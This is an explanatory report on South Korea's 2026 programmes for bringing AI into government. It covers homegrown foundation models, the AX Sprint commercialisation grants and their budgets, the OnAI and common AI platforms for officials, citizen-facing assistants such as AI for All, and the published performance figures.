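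The models are also probably not as good as the best free alternatives. In October Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member of the National Assembly, complained that the project had produced too little for all its publicity. Bae replied that the second evaluation had confirmed Korea's position as third in the world, and that the third round aimed for models close to the open models in use worldwide (Seo Hyo-bin and Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*). If the aim is still to get close to those models, a ministry that uses a Korean one may have to accept somewhat worse results. In return, it depends less on foreign companies and gives Korean developers a customer.

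#### Adapting a model to an agency's documents

An agency may want a model to answer officials' questions about its regulations. A foundation model can write good Korean, but it probably wasn't trained on the agency's internal manuals and may make up an answer.

The simplest solution is usually retrieval. Staff collect the documents, remove personal data and outdated versions, convert everything to plain text and split it into short passages. Software then turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an official asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and gives them to the model. The model writes its answer from them and can cite them, so the official can check the original. If a regulation changes, staff only have to replace the document.

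Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The agency collects hundreds or thousands of examples of good work, such as past applications paired with officials' reply letters, and trains the model on them. This helps with specialised vocabulary and fixed formats, but it takes GPUs and engineers, and the agency may have to repeat it when the rules change. Many organisations combine fine-tuning for style with retrieval for facts.

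In both cases, the agency should test the system on questions whose answers it already knows. Bad documents are a common cause of failure. For example, if the files contain two versions of a rule, the model may quote the wrong one with no warning that it might be wrong.

Retrieval needs few GPUs compared with training a model, and an agency can build a retrieval service on the common AI platform without making it a national project. The national projects in the table above mostly train new models, so they need many more GPUs. For the average government office, clean documents will probably matter more than a share of the 2,832 GPUs.

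### Spreading the results

Diffusion is the vaguest part of the plan. Outstanding projects are supposed to get more computing power, and the government will help extend them across the country, but the January reports do not explain what counts as outstanding or who decides. The government also wants to set up regional AI clusters where companies and agencies can try out advanced systems.

The science ministers' meeting has started to review the projects, which could provide a basis for such decisions. On 30 April Bae said that he would examine each ministry's progress in depth and that it was time to show the public some results, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Paik Kang-hoon Presides Over the 8th Science and Technology* (2026), whose machine translation gets Bae's name wrong. A month later the ministers reviewed progress, the technologies used and whether the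 data was ready in ten areas, including manufacturing, healthcare and food, The Asia Business Daily's *Paik Kyunghun* (2026) reported.

By early December there was little finished work to extend to other agencies. Even the food inspection project, which started several months before the national projects, runs until the end of December. Extending a finished project may also be difficult, because software built around one agency's forms and data may not suit another, and the new users need a budget to run it after any free GPUs are gone.

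### The two support centres

A ministry that wants help can turn to either of two support centres. The science ministry planned an "AX one-stop support centre" and the interior ministry a "public AI project support centre". In January the government described their jobs in almost the same words, saying both would provide AI technology, infrastructure and detailed information.

The ministries divide the work according to what each controls. The science ministry has the GPUs, the foundation models and the contacts with AI companies, so its centre suits projects that need to train a model or that mainly support an industry. The interior ministry's centre handles AI in public administration, including local governments.

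The interior ministry's centre opened in April 2026. It supports 30 core tasks, mostly in public services, government efficiency and disaster safety, according to Choi Ho (2026) in *AI 민주정부, 청사진을 넘어 현장으로*. These tasks are the first step towards bringing AI into all areas of government policy by 2030. The centre also supports 12 smaller projects that should get central ministries and local governments started.

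Besides the national projects and the 28 public AX projects, the science ministry has ten projects for everyday life, which it launched with its partner ministries and the companies on 5 June, according to Shin & Kim's *국민 체감 AI 서비스 확산을 위한 「AI 민생 10대 프로젝트」 본격 착수* (2026).

| List | Ministry in charge | Projects | What the support consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| National projects | Science | 52 | GPUs |
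| Public AX projects | Science, with the ministry concerned | 28 | Money for companies to build a service |
| Everyday-life projects | Science, with the ministry concerned | 10 | Money for companies to build a service |
| Core tasks | Interior | 30 | Selection and tracking as government priorities |
| Starter projects | Interior | 12 | Help with a first project |

The lists overlap in places. The National Tax Service, for example, is working with the science ministry on an AI adviser that answers taxpayers' questions by phone and chat, while the interior ministry's core tasks include bringing AI into all tax administration, from online returns to detecting tax evasion. The tax service could reasonably go to either centre for help, and the two ministries would have to make sure they were not paying for the same thing twice. A smaller agency with no AI experts would first have to work out what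 kind of project it has before it knows whom to ask.

### The AX360 portal

AX360 deals with part of this problem by putting in one place the details of projects, GPUs, models and suppliers that had been scattered across ministry and company websites. Ryu Je-myung, second vice minister of science, called this scattering the first difficulty for companies and agencies that want to use AI, according to Shin & Kim.

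The portal's directory of government AX projects is mainly for companies looking for government money or contracts. Users can filter the projects by the body that ordered them and by type, such as research or a trial of existing technology.

Ministries will probably get more out of the other two directories. The one on resources compares types of GPU and private providers' prices for them, and explains how to apply for the government's own GPUs. It also lists AI models with their prices and examples of their use, including the versions of the homegrown models from the second evaluation. For data, it links to public and commercial platforms, where users have to get the data themselves.

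The other directory lists Korean AI companies and their products, with their functions, prices and earlier customers. A health agency could, for instance, search for companies that offer security software for medical AI. The companies' own industry association helps run the portal, so an agency would be wise to treat the entries as candidates and test the products itself.

AX360 is not yet connected to the one-stop plan, so an agency can look up resources and companies on the portal but has to apply for planning advice elsewhere. At the launch in August, the science ministry promised that agencies would later be able to apply through the portal and attach the resources and companies they had found there.

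## How does the largest programme, AX Sprint, work?

AX Sprint pays companies to finish AI products that are almost ready to sell. Its full name is the "AI application product rapid commercialisation support programme", and "sprint" refers to the one-to-two-year deadline for getting a product to market. Ten ministries choose and fund the products. The programme is for companies, though universities and research institutes can join a project.

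### Why the government created it

When the government launched AX Sprint in March 2026, officials said that interest in AI was high but workplaces were slow to adopt it. Earlier support programmes concentrated on developing technology, so a company could finish one with a working prototype but still have to set up production, get the product certified and find a first customer. AX Sprint is meant to help with these steps.

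Companies complain about the same gap. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, told an industry event in Seoul in November 2026 that Korean firms had good technology but few chances to test it in the field (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *GPU·AI 모델 다음은 '현장'…정부·기업, AX 실증 속도*).

### The missing feasibility study

The government waived the preliminary feasibility study for AX Sprint in 2025, DigitalToday reported. Such a study assesses whether a project's benefits justify its cost, and it can take most of a year. A study started in the summer of 2025 would probably still have been running when parliament voted on the budget in December, and AX Sprint might have had to wait for the 2027 budget. Instead, the ministries began calling for applications on 19 March 2026.

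Such waivers have become common for AI. The government exempted 20 new projects in the 2026 budget, 14 of them related to AI, according to Bizhankook's *Government-led AI Bubble?*. In August 2026 it exempted several more, including an AI data centre and a semiconductor cluster in the southwest, according to Financial News' *Semiconductor, AI, and Regional Medical School Projects Exempted from Preliminary Feasibility Reviews* (2026).

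The disadvantage is that AX Sprint started without the usual estimate of what its products would be worth. In November 2025, when the programme was still called "AX-Sprint 300", analysts at the National Assembly Budget Office objected that several ministries would separately manage projects with the same content, and that the government had not applied the feasibility rules consistently. The analysts expected confusion, The Asia Business Daily reported, and critics also said the programme had too few detailed plans and management tools.

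Bizhankook named two likely areas of overlap. The health ministry and the food and drug ministry could both fund medical products, and the science and small-business ministries could both fund products for industry. The land ministry's call for applications promised that ministries would check with each other before choosing projects, to avoid paying twice. This should stop a company from collecting two grants for one product, though it does less to stop two ministries from funding similar products by different companies.

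### How much money there is

The budget covers two years. The figures below are in billions of won.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and subsidies | 473.5 | 140.5 | 614.0 |
| Loans | 140.0 | 0 | 140.0 |
| Total | 613.5 | 140.5 | 754.0 |

The total was worth about $495 million in June 2026, according to Herald Business' *Government selects 229 AI commercialization projects*. DigitalToday's English report on the selected products overstates it tenfold, at 7.54 trillion won. The grants will average roughly 2.5 billion won per product if the ministries fill all 246 planned places.

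The loans are for small and medium-sized companies, which can borrow up to 10 billion won each at reduced interest. Fourteen loans of that size would use up the money. A company that wins an AX Sprint grant can apply for a loan at any time and skip one of the usual assessments. Other small companies that make or use certain AI products also seem to be eligible. Some of the loans may therefore go to companies without a selected product, although news reports usually describe the whole 754 billion won as support for the selected products.

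*Announcement of the AX-Sprint programme to support artificial intelligence application products* (2026), by the trade policy monitor Global Trade Alert, lists both the grants and the loans as "certainly harmful". Global Trade Alert uses this label for state measures that almost certainly put foreign competitors at a disadvantage. The label does not measure whether the programme is good for Korea.

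### The five areas and ten ministries

AX Sprint covers five areas. A press release by TIPA, the small-business ministry's technology agency, lists all the ministries involved (*제조분야 인공지능 응용제품 신속 상용화 지원사업 37개 과제 선정*, 2026). Judging by their responsibilities, the ministries divide the areas roughly as follows.

| Area | Ministries |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Industry; SMEs and startups |
| Agriculture, livestock and fisheries | Agriculture; oceans and fisheries |
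| Land and transport | Land |
| Health, welfare and environment | Health and welfare; food and drug safety; climate |
| Daily life, security and defence | Science; defence |

The boundaries are not strict. For example, the industry ministry supports both equipment inspection robots and home appliances. The small-business ministry concentrates on improving processes in small factories, and the science ministry on everyday services, networks and security.

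### Agile and Build-up

The government planned 145 projects on the Agile track, for products that can be launched within a year, and 101 on the Build-up track, for products that need up to two years. A company can apply alone or in a consortium, which typically includes an AI developer and a "demand company" that will use the product, such as a factory that needs an inspection robot.

Each ministry runs its own call and can add conditions. The land ministry accepts only technology that has gone beyond laboratory tests and is about to go on sale. The small-business ministry has a category for regional projects, in which a leading local company forms a consortium with other firms, institutions and universities. These projects must also include the local technopark, a public body that supports companies in its region, to help with planning.

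The ministries took applications for about a month. TIPA held information sessions in Daejeon, Gwangju and Busan, which probably helped companies outside the capital. The land ministry judged proposals on how likely they were to succeed commercially and how much the public would benefit.

### What the money can pay for

The grants fund the last stage before a product goes on sale. Under the land ministry's guide for applicants, a company can use the money to rent GPUs from a cloud provider, build prototypes and equipment, prepare data, and pay for tests and certification. It can also spend it on advertising, trade fairs and business trips. Other ministries' rules may differ.

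Three kinds of spending have a limit, calculated as a share of the project's total cost:

- Labour can be at most 30%.
- Work by outside contractors can be at most 50%.
- Patents and other intellectual property can be at most 10%.

The company must contribute both in cash and in kind. Only labour, materials and equipment it already owns count as contributions in kind, and the equipment can count at no more than 10% of the supply price. Employees whose full salary the company already pays normally count in kind. The project budget can pay cash for new staff and for engineers who work directly on the technology. An accounting firm checks the spending at the end.

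The limit on labour costs prevents the grant from becoming a general wage subsidy. It restricts software companies, whose main cost is usually salaries, more than robot makers, which have to buy motors and sensors. A software company can still hire contractors, but that is a strange thing to encourage if the aim is to strengthen Korean AI firms.

### An example from the land ministry

In a March 2026 notice, the land ministry offered funding for 13 land and transport projects. Eight Agile projects would each get 2.85 billion won for one year. Five Build-up projects would each get the same total over two years, at 1.425 billion won a year.

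The Agile projects run from June 2026 to May 2027. The Build-up projects end in December 2027, so their "two years" are 19 months spread over two budget years. The eight Agile projects cost the ministry 22.8 billion won and the five Build-up projects cost it 14.25 billion, for a total of 37.05 billion. About 29.9 billion of this falls in 2026.

A company that received one of these grants for an indoor delivery robot could spend up to 855 million won on labour, 1.425 billion on contractors and 285 million on patents, counting only the government's 2.85 billion won. The company's own contribution would increase the total cost and therefore all three limits.

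The same notice offered another 12 grants for roads and mobility (seven Agile and five Build-up) at the same rates. The ministry received 147 proposals for the 25 places and chose 26 (16 Agile and 10 Build-up). The selected projects will get 75 billion won over two years, according to Herald Business' *26 products selected through open competition; market launch targeted within 1-2 years*.

The two tracks together almost certainly receive 60 billion won of this money in 2026, and the other 15 billion would then be for the second year of the Build-up projects. At the advertised rate, the 16 Agile projects cost 45.6 billion, and the first year of the ten Build-up projects brings the total to 59.85 billion. Herald Business and Asia Business Daily's *Automated Office Delivery and Pothole Detection... Ministry of Land Accelerates AI Commercialization* (2026) assign the 60 billion to the Agile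 track alone and the 15 billion to Build-up, which is probably wrong.

The small-business ministry offers up to 2 billion won for a one-year project and up to 3 billion for a two-year project. Its 37 projects, 21 lasting one year and 16 lasting two, could therefore cost at most 90 billion won.

### The joint call of March 2026

The science, industry and small-business ministries advertised their share of AX Sprint in a joint call that also covered their other programmes for companies. The call followed from their October 2025 agreement to work together on AI in industry. It opened on 19 March 2026, the same day as the first AX Sprint calls, and six days later the ministries held a briefing in Seoul that companies could also watch online.

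AX Sprint was one of 11 projects in the call, which were worth 432 billion won in total, according to Financial News. AX Sprint's budget and the call's therefore overlap, so together they make up less than 44% of the 2.4 trillion won. The exact share is unclear because the published figures do not divide the 432 billion won by programme.

The other projects included a new programme for AI agents, in which each ministry has its own field. The science ministry develops the core technology for uses such as medical ultrasound and counselling. The industry ministry funds agents for factories, where they could plan production or manage stock. The small-business ministry funds systems of several agents for small manufacturers and for the food, beauty and pharmaceutical industries. Lee Jin-ho reported that the call also included older programmes, such as AI vouchers and smart factories.

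Some of these offers sound very similar, and a small manufacturer might qualify for both AX Sprint and the smart factory programme. According to TIPA, the main difference is that the smart factory programme aimed to install standard production and business management software in as many factories as possible, while AX Sprint is supposed to produce results that the public notices within one to two years.

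The programmes remained separate under the joint call. TIPA still selected the small-business ministry's AX Sprint projects itself, so the Budget Office's objection to separate management still applied.

### The selection of June 2026

On 19 June the budget ministry announced 229 selected products and services. The ministries had received 1,604 applications for the 246 places, about 6.5 per place. Some selections were still under way, and the ministries were advertising some places again, so the final number may be higher.

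Small and medium-sized companies won 188 of the 229 places, Park Doo-ho reported. Companies no more than seven years old won 59, and companies based outside the Seoul region won 98. These figures overlap because a company can belong to more than one group. They suggest that AX Sprint favours large companies less than critics of the AI budget feared, at least in the number of grants.

In 209 projects, the consortium includes a company that intends to use the product. This is probably the best feature of the design, because that company can point out early that a robot is too slow or does not fit through a door. It also partly makes up for the missing feasibility study, since each of these products has at least one interested customer. That customer may still not buy, and one customer does not prove that a wider market exists.

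About 41% of the projects use a Korean AI model and 31% use Korean AI chips. The government wants its AI spending to create customers for both, but most of the winning companies evidently use other suppliers or do not need these components.

### Some of the products

Korean prisons may get a platform that combines and analyses data about inmates to predict how much risk each one poses. It is meant to make prison staff more efficient. Choi Hyo-kyung reported that its developers presented the project on 5 August 2026, when the science ministry held a joint kick-off meeting for AX Sprint and two other programmes based on Korean AI chips. Choi does not say which programme funds each project, but this one was among the products meant for sale, so AX Sprint probably funds it.

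If so, the prison platform is an odd fit for a market-focused programme, because its main customer would be the state. The government would pay a company to develop the product and might then pay again to use it, so sales alone would be a poor measure of success. The spending could still be worthwhile, since the prison service would get a tool that a company might not have built at its own risk.

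Most of the other products have private customers. The small-business ministry is funding a system for makers of soy sauce, fermented pastes and similar foods. It learns from past fermentation data and warns the maker when a batch is going wrong, which should make quality more consistent. The ministry is also funding a system that analyses a customer's skin tone and favourite colours, designs a suitable cosmetic and turns the design into a recipe for mass production.

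Several of the land ministry's projects aim to improve safety. One company is building a robot to do dangerous demolition work. A contactless device measures several biological signals from railway workers to find those at high risk of an accident or illness. For roads, the ministry chose technology that detects potholes automatically and a robot that protects workers at roadworks.

The selection also includes a walking aid that analyses how an older person walks to prevent falls. A rescue system for the Han River in Seoul detects sounds of distress and sends out drones and life-saving equipment. The list includes many robots, among them the cucumber and strawberry harvesters that featured in much of the news coverage.

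### What had reached the market by December

No AX Sprint product appears to have gone on sale by early December 2026, but it is too early to call this a failure. The ministries chose most of the products in June and then had to sign agreements with the companies, and the science ministry held its kick-off meeting only in August. The land ministry's Agile projects have until May 2027, so mid-2027 is the earliest reasonable time to judge the programme by its launches.

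Even then, companies may be able to report success without many sales. The land ministry's guide gives examples of targets that an applicant could set. Some are demanding, such as launching a number of products or reaching a certain revenue, but others are much easier, such as signing a memorandum of understanding or taking part in an exhibition. If many companies rely on the easier targets, good reported results will be weak evidence that anyone uses the products.

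The government has also promised to help with sales. Officials planned to ask each company about legal obstacles while signing the agreements. If a rule blocks a product, the company may be able to use a regulatory sandbox, which lets it try out the product under temporary exemptions.

The Public Procurement Service, which buys goods for the government, can also designate a good product as "innovative", which lets public bodies buy it directly from the company without a competitive tender. It also buys some of these products with its own money and gives them to public bodies to try. In August 2026 it was due to introduce separate assessment criteria for AI products.

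These trial purchases could give a small company its first public customer, and their budget rose from 52.9 billion won in 2025 to 83.9 billion in 2026. But AX Sprint products compete for that money with all other kinds of innovative products. Even if they got all of it, the 229 products would average only about 370 million won each, so most will have to find private buyers.

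## Which AI tools are officials and citizens getting?

Korean civil servants mostly get AI through two systems that the interior ministry is introducing across the government. The common AI platform provides models and the computing power to run them. OnAI is a work system for officials' computers and phones that combines AI with messaging, documents and meetings. The two are easy to confuse, and *AI 민원부터 AI 순찰차·재해복구까지…미래 행정기술 총출동* (Nam Hyuk-woo, 2026) calls OnAI the common AI platform. Citizens have separate services, such as one that lets them order certificates by chatting with an AI in the Naver or Kakao app.

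### The common AI platform

Officials do much of their work on an internal network cut off from the internet, so they cannot paste confidential files directly into ChatGPT. The common AI platform brings AI models onto that network. Central ministries and local governments share the models and GPUs, so they don't each have to buy their own. The government began building the platform in May 2025 and started a trial that November, according to Seo Hyo-bin's *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니* (2026).

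Suppose an official at a city hall has to answer a complaint about a building permit. A typical request would go roughly like this:

1. The official types a question on an office computer, and the internal network carries it to the platform.
2. If the city has connected its own manuals and regulations, software searches them for relevant passages.
3. The question and the passages go to a model that suits the task. One model may be better at summarising, another at translating.
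4. The model writes a draft, ideally with references to the passages it used.
5. The official checks the references, corrects the draft and sends the reply.

The government eventually wants the platform to run agents that carry out whole administrative tasks. An agent could, for example, check a permit file and prepare the next letter.

#### The models and their suppliers

Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud supply the platform, each with its own software and set of models. In October 2026, the office of Kim Jang-kyom, an opposition member of the National Assembly, obtained the full list of models from the science ministry.

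| Supplier and software | Korean models | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung SDS, FabriX | Samsung LLM; Upstage's Solar Open2 | Google's Gemma 4 Vision; OpenAI's GPT-OSS; Meta's Llama 3.3 |
| Naver Cloud, Clova Studio for Gov | Naver's HCX-GOV-Think; LG's K-EXAONE | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra; OpenAI's GPT-OSS; two models based on Google's Gemma |

The usual count is 11 models, seven of them foreign, but it includes GPT-OSS twice because both suppliers offer it. Critics dislike the foreign majority, which does look odd given the government's large spending on Korean models. An industry source told Seo that Korean models could not realistically replace the foreign ones yet.

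The foreign models pose less risk to secrecy than they may seem to. GPT-OSS, for example, is an open-weight model, which others can install on their own machines, so officials' questions do not have to go to its developer, OpenAI. Korea still depends on foreign companies to keep publishing better versions.

LG and Upstage, two of the three teams left in the government's foundation model contest, have models on the platform, but the third, SK Telecom, does not.

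#### Users and applications

The government does not appear to have published how many officials use the common platform, and it is unclear what agencies have built on it. The AI company 42Maru, which works on the platform with Naver, has projects in mine safety, psychological care and Busan's city administration, according to Nam, but some of these may run on other systems.

In June 2026 the budget ministry announced that it would use AI throughout its internal work, Kim Beom-ju reported for the news agency Newspim. Budget officials can use it to search for projects that resemble or duplicate each other, check what a project is doing and follow how its budget has changed. This could be very useful for the AI transformation plan itself, since many of its projects sound alike.

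### OnAI

OnAI drafts reports, writes meeting minutes, and searches and summarises documents. It also includes email, group chats and video meetings. Officials on business trips can use it on their phones to read documents, join meetings and report to their superiors. In Samsung SDS's version, they can view documents on a phone but cannot download them or take screenshots.

Each agency chooses between two commercial products, Samsung SDS's Brity Works and Naver Cloud's Naver Works. By mid-August 2026, nine central ministries had chosen Samsung's product and seven had chosen Naver's (Jang Yu-mi, 2026, *공무원 AI 플랫폼 경쟁 2라운드…삼성SDS·네이버, 28개 기관 놓고 맞붙는다*). Samsung emphasises security and mobile work. Naver has added a search function that brings current outside information into the government network, where officials can use it alongside their ministry's documents. Naver also planned to send engineers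 to agencies from September to find tasks for AI agents and build the agents.

The money for OnAI therefore goes largely to two big companies. An industry source told Jang that the companies valued the contracts mainly for what they could sell later, such as agents, cloud services and security. An agency that has moved its messages, meetings and documents into one company's product will probably find it inconvenient to buy these additional services from another.

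#### The rollout

The interior, science and budget ministries and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety were using OnAI in April 2026. The Asia Business Daily reported at the time that the interior ministry would gradually extend OnAI to 47 central agencies from June. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook promised in July to reach all 47 by the end of the year, as Ahn Young-kook (2026) reported in *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전*.

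The interior ministry planned for 19 agencies to have OnAI by the end of July, 15 more in September and the last 13 in November, but the actual numbers were lower.

| Date in 2026 | Agencies with OnAI | Planned total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4 | 4 |
| 21 July | 9 | |
| End of July | 19, with some work left | 19 |
| September | 20 | 34 by the end of the month |
| 13 October | 25 | 34 |
| End of November | no published figure | 47 |

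*공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도* (Kang Seong-jeon, 2026) gives the 21 July figure, which covers only agencies that had finished introducing the platform. This probably explains the jump to 19 within ten days. The Seoul Shinmun gave the October figure of 25, nine fewer than planned.

In early December the ministry still aimed to connect 47 agencies by the end of the year. To do so, it would have to add 22 in the eleven weeks after 13 October, although the previous 21 had taken more than five months. The ministry could meet the target because it can connect several agencies at once, but a delay into 2027 would not be surprising.

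#### Officials who build their own tools

Some officials with no background in programming have used AI to build their own tools for automating repetitive parts of their jobs, and have shared them with colleagues and other agencies. The government certifies some of these officials as "AI champions". In September, Nam described a group of eight that included staff from the unification and foreign ministries.

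The interior ministry and the National Information Society Agency (NIA), which supports digital government, are testing the AI Government Lab, a shared environment for this work. Kang Seong-jeon reported in November that they want to study the results of the 2026 trial and open the lab to more officials in 2027. To do this, they have to decide how to give officials a development environment, check a tool's security, and let other agencies find it.

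The ministry has also been drafting rules on who owns the tools that officials build and how those officials are rewarded. It hoped to publish them as early as November, according to an October report by Kang. Maintenance will need rules too, because Korean civil servants often change jobs, and an office that relies on a tool can lose the employee who built it.

### The 30 core tasks and 12 starter projects

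The interior ministry chose the 30 core tasks from areas where it thought AI would make a large difference and where the need was urgent. They are priorities for the whole government, so a task can be as broad as the entire tax administration. The 12 starter projects are smaller, and each helps one central or local body build a service.

The starter projects appear to share about 19.6 billion won in 2026, an average of 1.6 billion each. This is the budget of a support programme for 12 public bodies that Choi Hye-rim and Kim Hyung-gu (2026) describe in *공무원 3만3천명이 쓰는 '온AI'… 성과측정 없이 양에만 집중*. Most of the money presumably goes to the companies that build the services for the agencies.

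#### Tax advice

The most visible part of the tax project for taxpayers is a planned AI adviser. A shop owner who is unsure which costs are deductible currently has to search the tax service's website or call during office hours. With the adviser, the owner could ask by phone or chat and get an answer in ordinary language.

Tax is a good test for such a service because many people ask similar questions, most of which have answers in written rules. But the rules change every year, and a small detail can change the answer. A taxpayer who follows wrong advice may have to pay a penalty, so the service needs to identify questions that a human should answer.

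The task also includes detecting tax evasion, which needs different safeguards. A mistake could lead to an investigation of an honest taxpayer, who might never learn that an AI system had suggested it.

#### The conversational portal

Government24 is the main website where Koreans apply for official documents and benefits. Until recently, users had to know the official name of a procedure, such as "passport reissue", to find it. In the AI version, which the interior ministry has been testing since 9 March 2026, they can write "I lost my passport".

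The AI identifies what the person needs and suggests a procedure. The site shows the suggestion next to the ordinary keyword results, with a link straight to the application, which the user completes in the usual way. This design is sensible because someone who gets a bad suggestion can still use the normal search.

Choi Ho reported in June that the ministry wants to introduce the next version, an agent that issues documents in response to a spoken request, around the end of 2026. Someone who needs proof of address, for example, could ask for a copy of their resident registration.

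### Services for citizens

Since March 2026, Koreans have been able to obtain about 100 kinds of electronic certificate and book some 1,200 public facilities by chatting with the AI secretary in the Naver and Kakao apps. The interior ministry developed the service with the two companies. Most Koreans already have at least one of the apps, so they don't need to install another.

Advice on civil petitions, which in Korea include all kinds of applications, enquiries and complaints to public offices, is due to follow in 2027. Choi Ho (2026) reported in *국민주권, AI로 구현… 'AI민주정부' 실현 본격화* that the interior ministry presented its plan to the cabinet on 25 August. An AI adviser would be available around the clock in five fields, including tax, welfare and farming. The ministry also plans a platform where citizens can propose and debate policies.

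Officials would use AI to analyse the proposals, according to the Seoul Shinmun's *내년부터 세금·돌봄도 AI 상담…‘AI 정부’ 뭐가 달라지나* (2026). This could help if thousands arrive at once, but a summary can easily omit an unusual idea that only one person proposed. The government has promised to set ethical standards and assess the effects of its AI systems. It also wants to train 20,000 AI specialists within the civil service.

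Kim Hyung-chul, the head of the NIA, wants citizens to reach every service through a single AI, as Jang Yu-mi (2026) reported in *'NIA 수장' 김형철 "AI 정부 하나로 연결*. Korea has many portals with "24" in their names, and Kim hopes people will no longer have to know which one they need. For now the number of entry points is growing, and critics say that some of the new services duplicate each other.

#### AI for All

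"AI for All" is a free AI assistant for everyone in the country, due to launch in December 2026. The science ministry is in charge of it and has promised no usage limits. In July, the ministry said its main reasons for the project were to make Koreans less dependent on foreign AI services, which can raise their prices or shut down, and to help people who have been left behind digitally. The assistant is to use Korean models and help people find and apply for public services, according to *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh Hyunjeong, 2026) on the government website Korea.net.

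Three companies are building their own versions, which Lee Gu-soon compared for the Financial News in November:

- SK Telecom's version uses its own model, A.X K2, and also works by phone call and text message. The company wants to connect it to Government24 so that it can issue certificates.
- KT connects its assistant to partners such as the web portal Daum, the property site Zigbang and the educational broadcaster EBS.
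- Kakao is putting its assistant into KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app, and plans to add searches, bookings and applications.

The phone version could matter most for the digital divide, since many older people are more comfortable with a call than an app.

The ministry had planned a test version for late September, but the companies tested theirs with a closed group in October and November. The government wanted to use the results to decide what data the assistants could access and how to expand them. The late testing left little time before the launch, and in mid-November an industry source still complained that there was no common standard for accessing public data and administrative systems.

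The assistants' usefulness will depend on that access. In a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59 that the Financial News commissioned, 68.5% wanted to use AI for All to search for information and get answers, and 38.6% wanted to use it to find and apply for government support and public services. Existing chatbots can answer general questions, so public services are where a government-backed assistant could offer something new.

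Public bodies say they cannot give private companies blanket access to personal data. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy regulator, has argued that one-time consent is not enough for AI agents and that organisations must keep checking how an agent uses its powers. It was also unclear whether the company or the public office would be liable if an assistant submitted the wrong application. Someone who missed a benefit deadline because of such a mistake would need an answer quickly.

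### Which tools does the 2.4 trillion won pay for?

The public figures do not show whether any of the 2.4 trillion won is for OnAI, the common AI platform, the AI secretary or AI for All. The government began building the common platform in 2025, so at least some of the money for it came from an earlier budget.

The science ministry's public AI transformation (AX) projects, including the tax adviser, are the tools most clearly linked to the spending plan, because the August 2025 budget proposal counted the public AX programme in its AX total. The proposal also included 23.9 billion won for AI in police patrols and disaster response. At a public AI fair in June 2026, the police showed a patrol car and drones that use AI to look for missing people, detect unusual behaviour and identify vehicles and people. The police had not yet put the system into regular use, but it fits the description of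 that budget item.

The public AX programme, police and disaster projects, and personalised welfare account for about 159 billion of the 200 billion won that the proposal set aside for public services. The remaining 41 billion or so could include OnAI, the common platform or the starter projects, but this is a guess. Even if the starter projects' 19.6 billion won all came from the AX budget, it would be less than 1% of the 2.4 trillion won total.

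### How well do the tools work?

The published figures cover use, speed and accuracy, but some are only targets. The table also includes one older tool, taken from the OECD's review, that helps officials prepare documents for buying software.

| Tool | Figure | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnAI in 20 agencies | 33,300 people, or 70–80% of staff | Monthly users in September 2026 and share of staff who use it | Measured |
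| OnAI in the interior ministry | About 40% | Average share of staff who log in each week | Measured |
| AI Government24 | 28.48 million | Cumulative users over about three months | Measured |
| Wildfire forecasts | Within 6 minutes, at least 90% faster | Time to predict how a fire will spread | Reported by the government |
| Purchasing assistant | 70% less time, 99.9% accuracy | Time to prepare documents; compliance with the rules | Reported to the OECD |
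| Local tax adviser | 80% | Accuracy of its answers | Target for 2027 |
| Search tool for officials | 80% | Accuracy in finding supporting material | Target for 2027 |
| Agents for the personnel ministry | At least 30% less time | Time to process reviews | Target |

The OnAI figures of 70–80% and 40% could both be right. The interior ministry's 40% comes from data it gave to the lawmaker Kim Sun-min, which Edaily reported in *‘공무원 AI’ 확산 속도 내지만…주무부처 접속률 40%* (2026). If the 70–80% is a monthly rate, it includes officials who open OnAI only once or twice a month. A weekly rate leaves many of them out. Still, 40% is low for the ministry that runs the programme and was among the first to use it.

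Neither figure measures how much officials use AI. OnAI also contains their email and messages, so an official may log in every day without using the AI.

The figure for AI Government24 is even harder to interpret. Korea has about 52 million people, and more than half of them are unlikely to have tried a new government search tool within three months, so the total probably includes the same people several times. It may also include visitors who only wanted the keyword results that the site displays alongside the AI's suggestion.

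The wildfire system has the most impressive result. If its six-minute forecast is at least 90% faster than the old method, the old method took an hour or more, long enough for a fire in strong wind to reach the next village. But the speed is useful only if the forecast is accurate, and the published figures do not include its accuracy.

The purchasing assistant, part of a digital project that cost 1.7 billion won, shows that a modest tool can save a lot of time. However, the OECD took the figures from the Korean government's answers to a survey and does not explain how officials measured the saving. The tool also predates the 2026 AX budget.

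The 80% targets are modest. An adviser that just meets its target would get one in five questions about local taxes wrong. That error rate may be acceptable in a search tool for officials, because a trained person can notice when a document does not fit the question, but a citizen asking about property tax usually cannot tell that an answer is wrong. The ministry would need to publish the kinds of mistakes the adviser makes, because a wrong deadline is much more harmful than a slightly incomplete answer.

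#### The OECD's view

The OECD ranks Korea first among 33 countries for the maturity of AI in government, with a score of 0.89 out of 1 against an average of 0.53. The ranking uses 2023 data and mainly assesses whether a government has foundations such as strategies and safeguards. It also considers how widely the government uses AI, but a high score does not prove that the tools work well.

The review found that actual use was less even. Of 13 Korean public institutions the OECD surveyed in 2024, eight used AI to improve internal work and eight used it for services and policymaking. None used it for financial management, purchasing or fraud prevention, although another part of the government had the purchasing assistant. The budget ministry's new AI begins to fill the gap in financial management.

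The OECD also criticised Korea for not having a complete public register of the AI systems its government uses. The Netherlands, for example, has a website where people can look up a system's purpose, data and role in decisions. The project directory on Korea's AX360 portal, which opened after the review, is meant mainly for companies and would be little help to a citizen who suspects that AI influenced a decision.

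In a 30 November 2026 report on governments in general, the OECD warned that saving time on individual tasks does not necessarily make a whole organisation more productive. For example, an official who drafts a report in half the time may just wait longer for a superior to approve it. The OECD wants governments to measure an office's performance before and after it gets AI, and use the results to decide whether to expand or stop a project. It also wants them to look at fairness, service quality and public trust.

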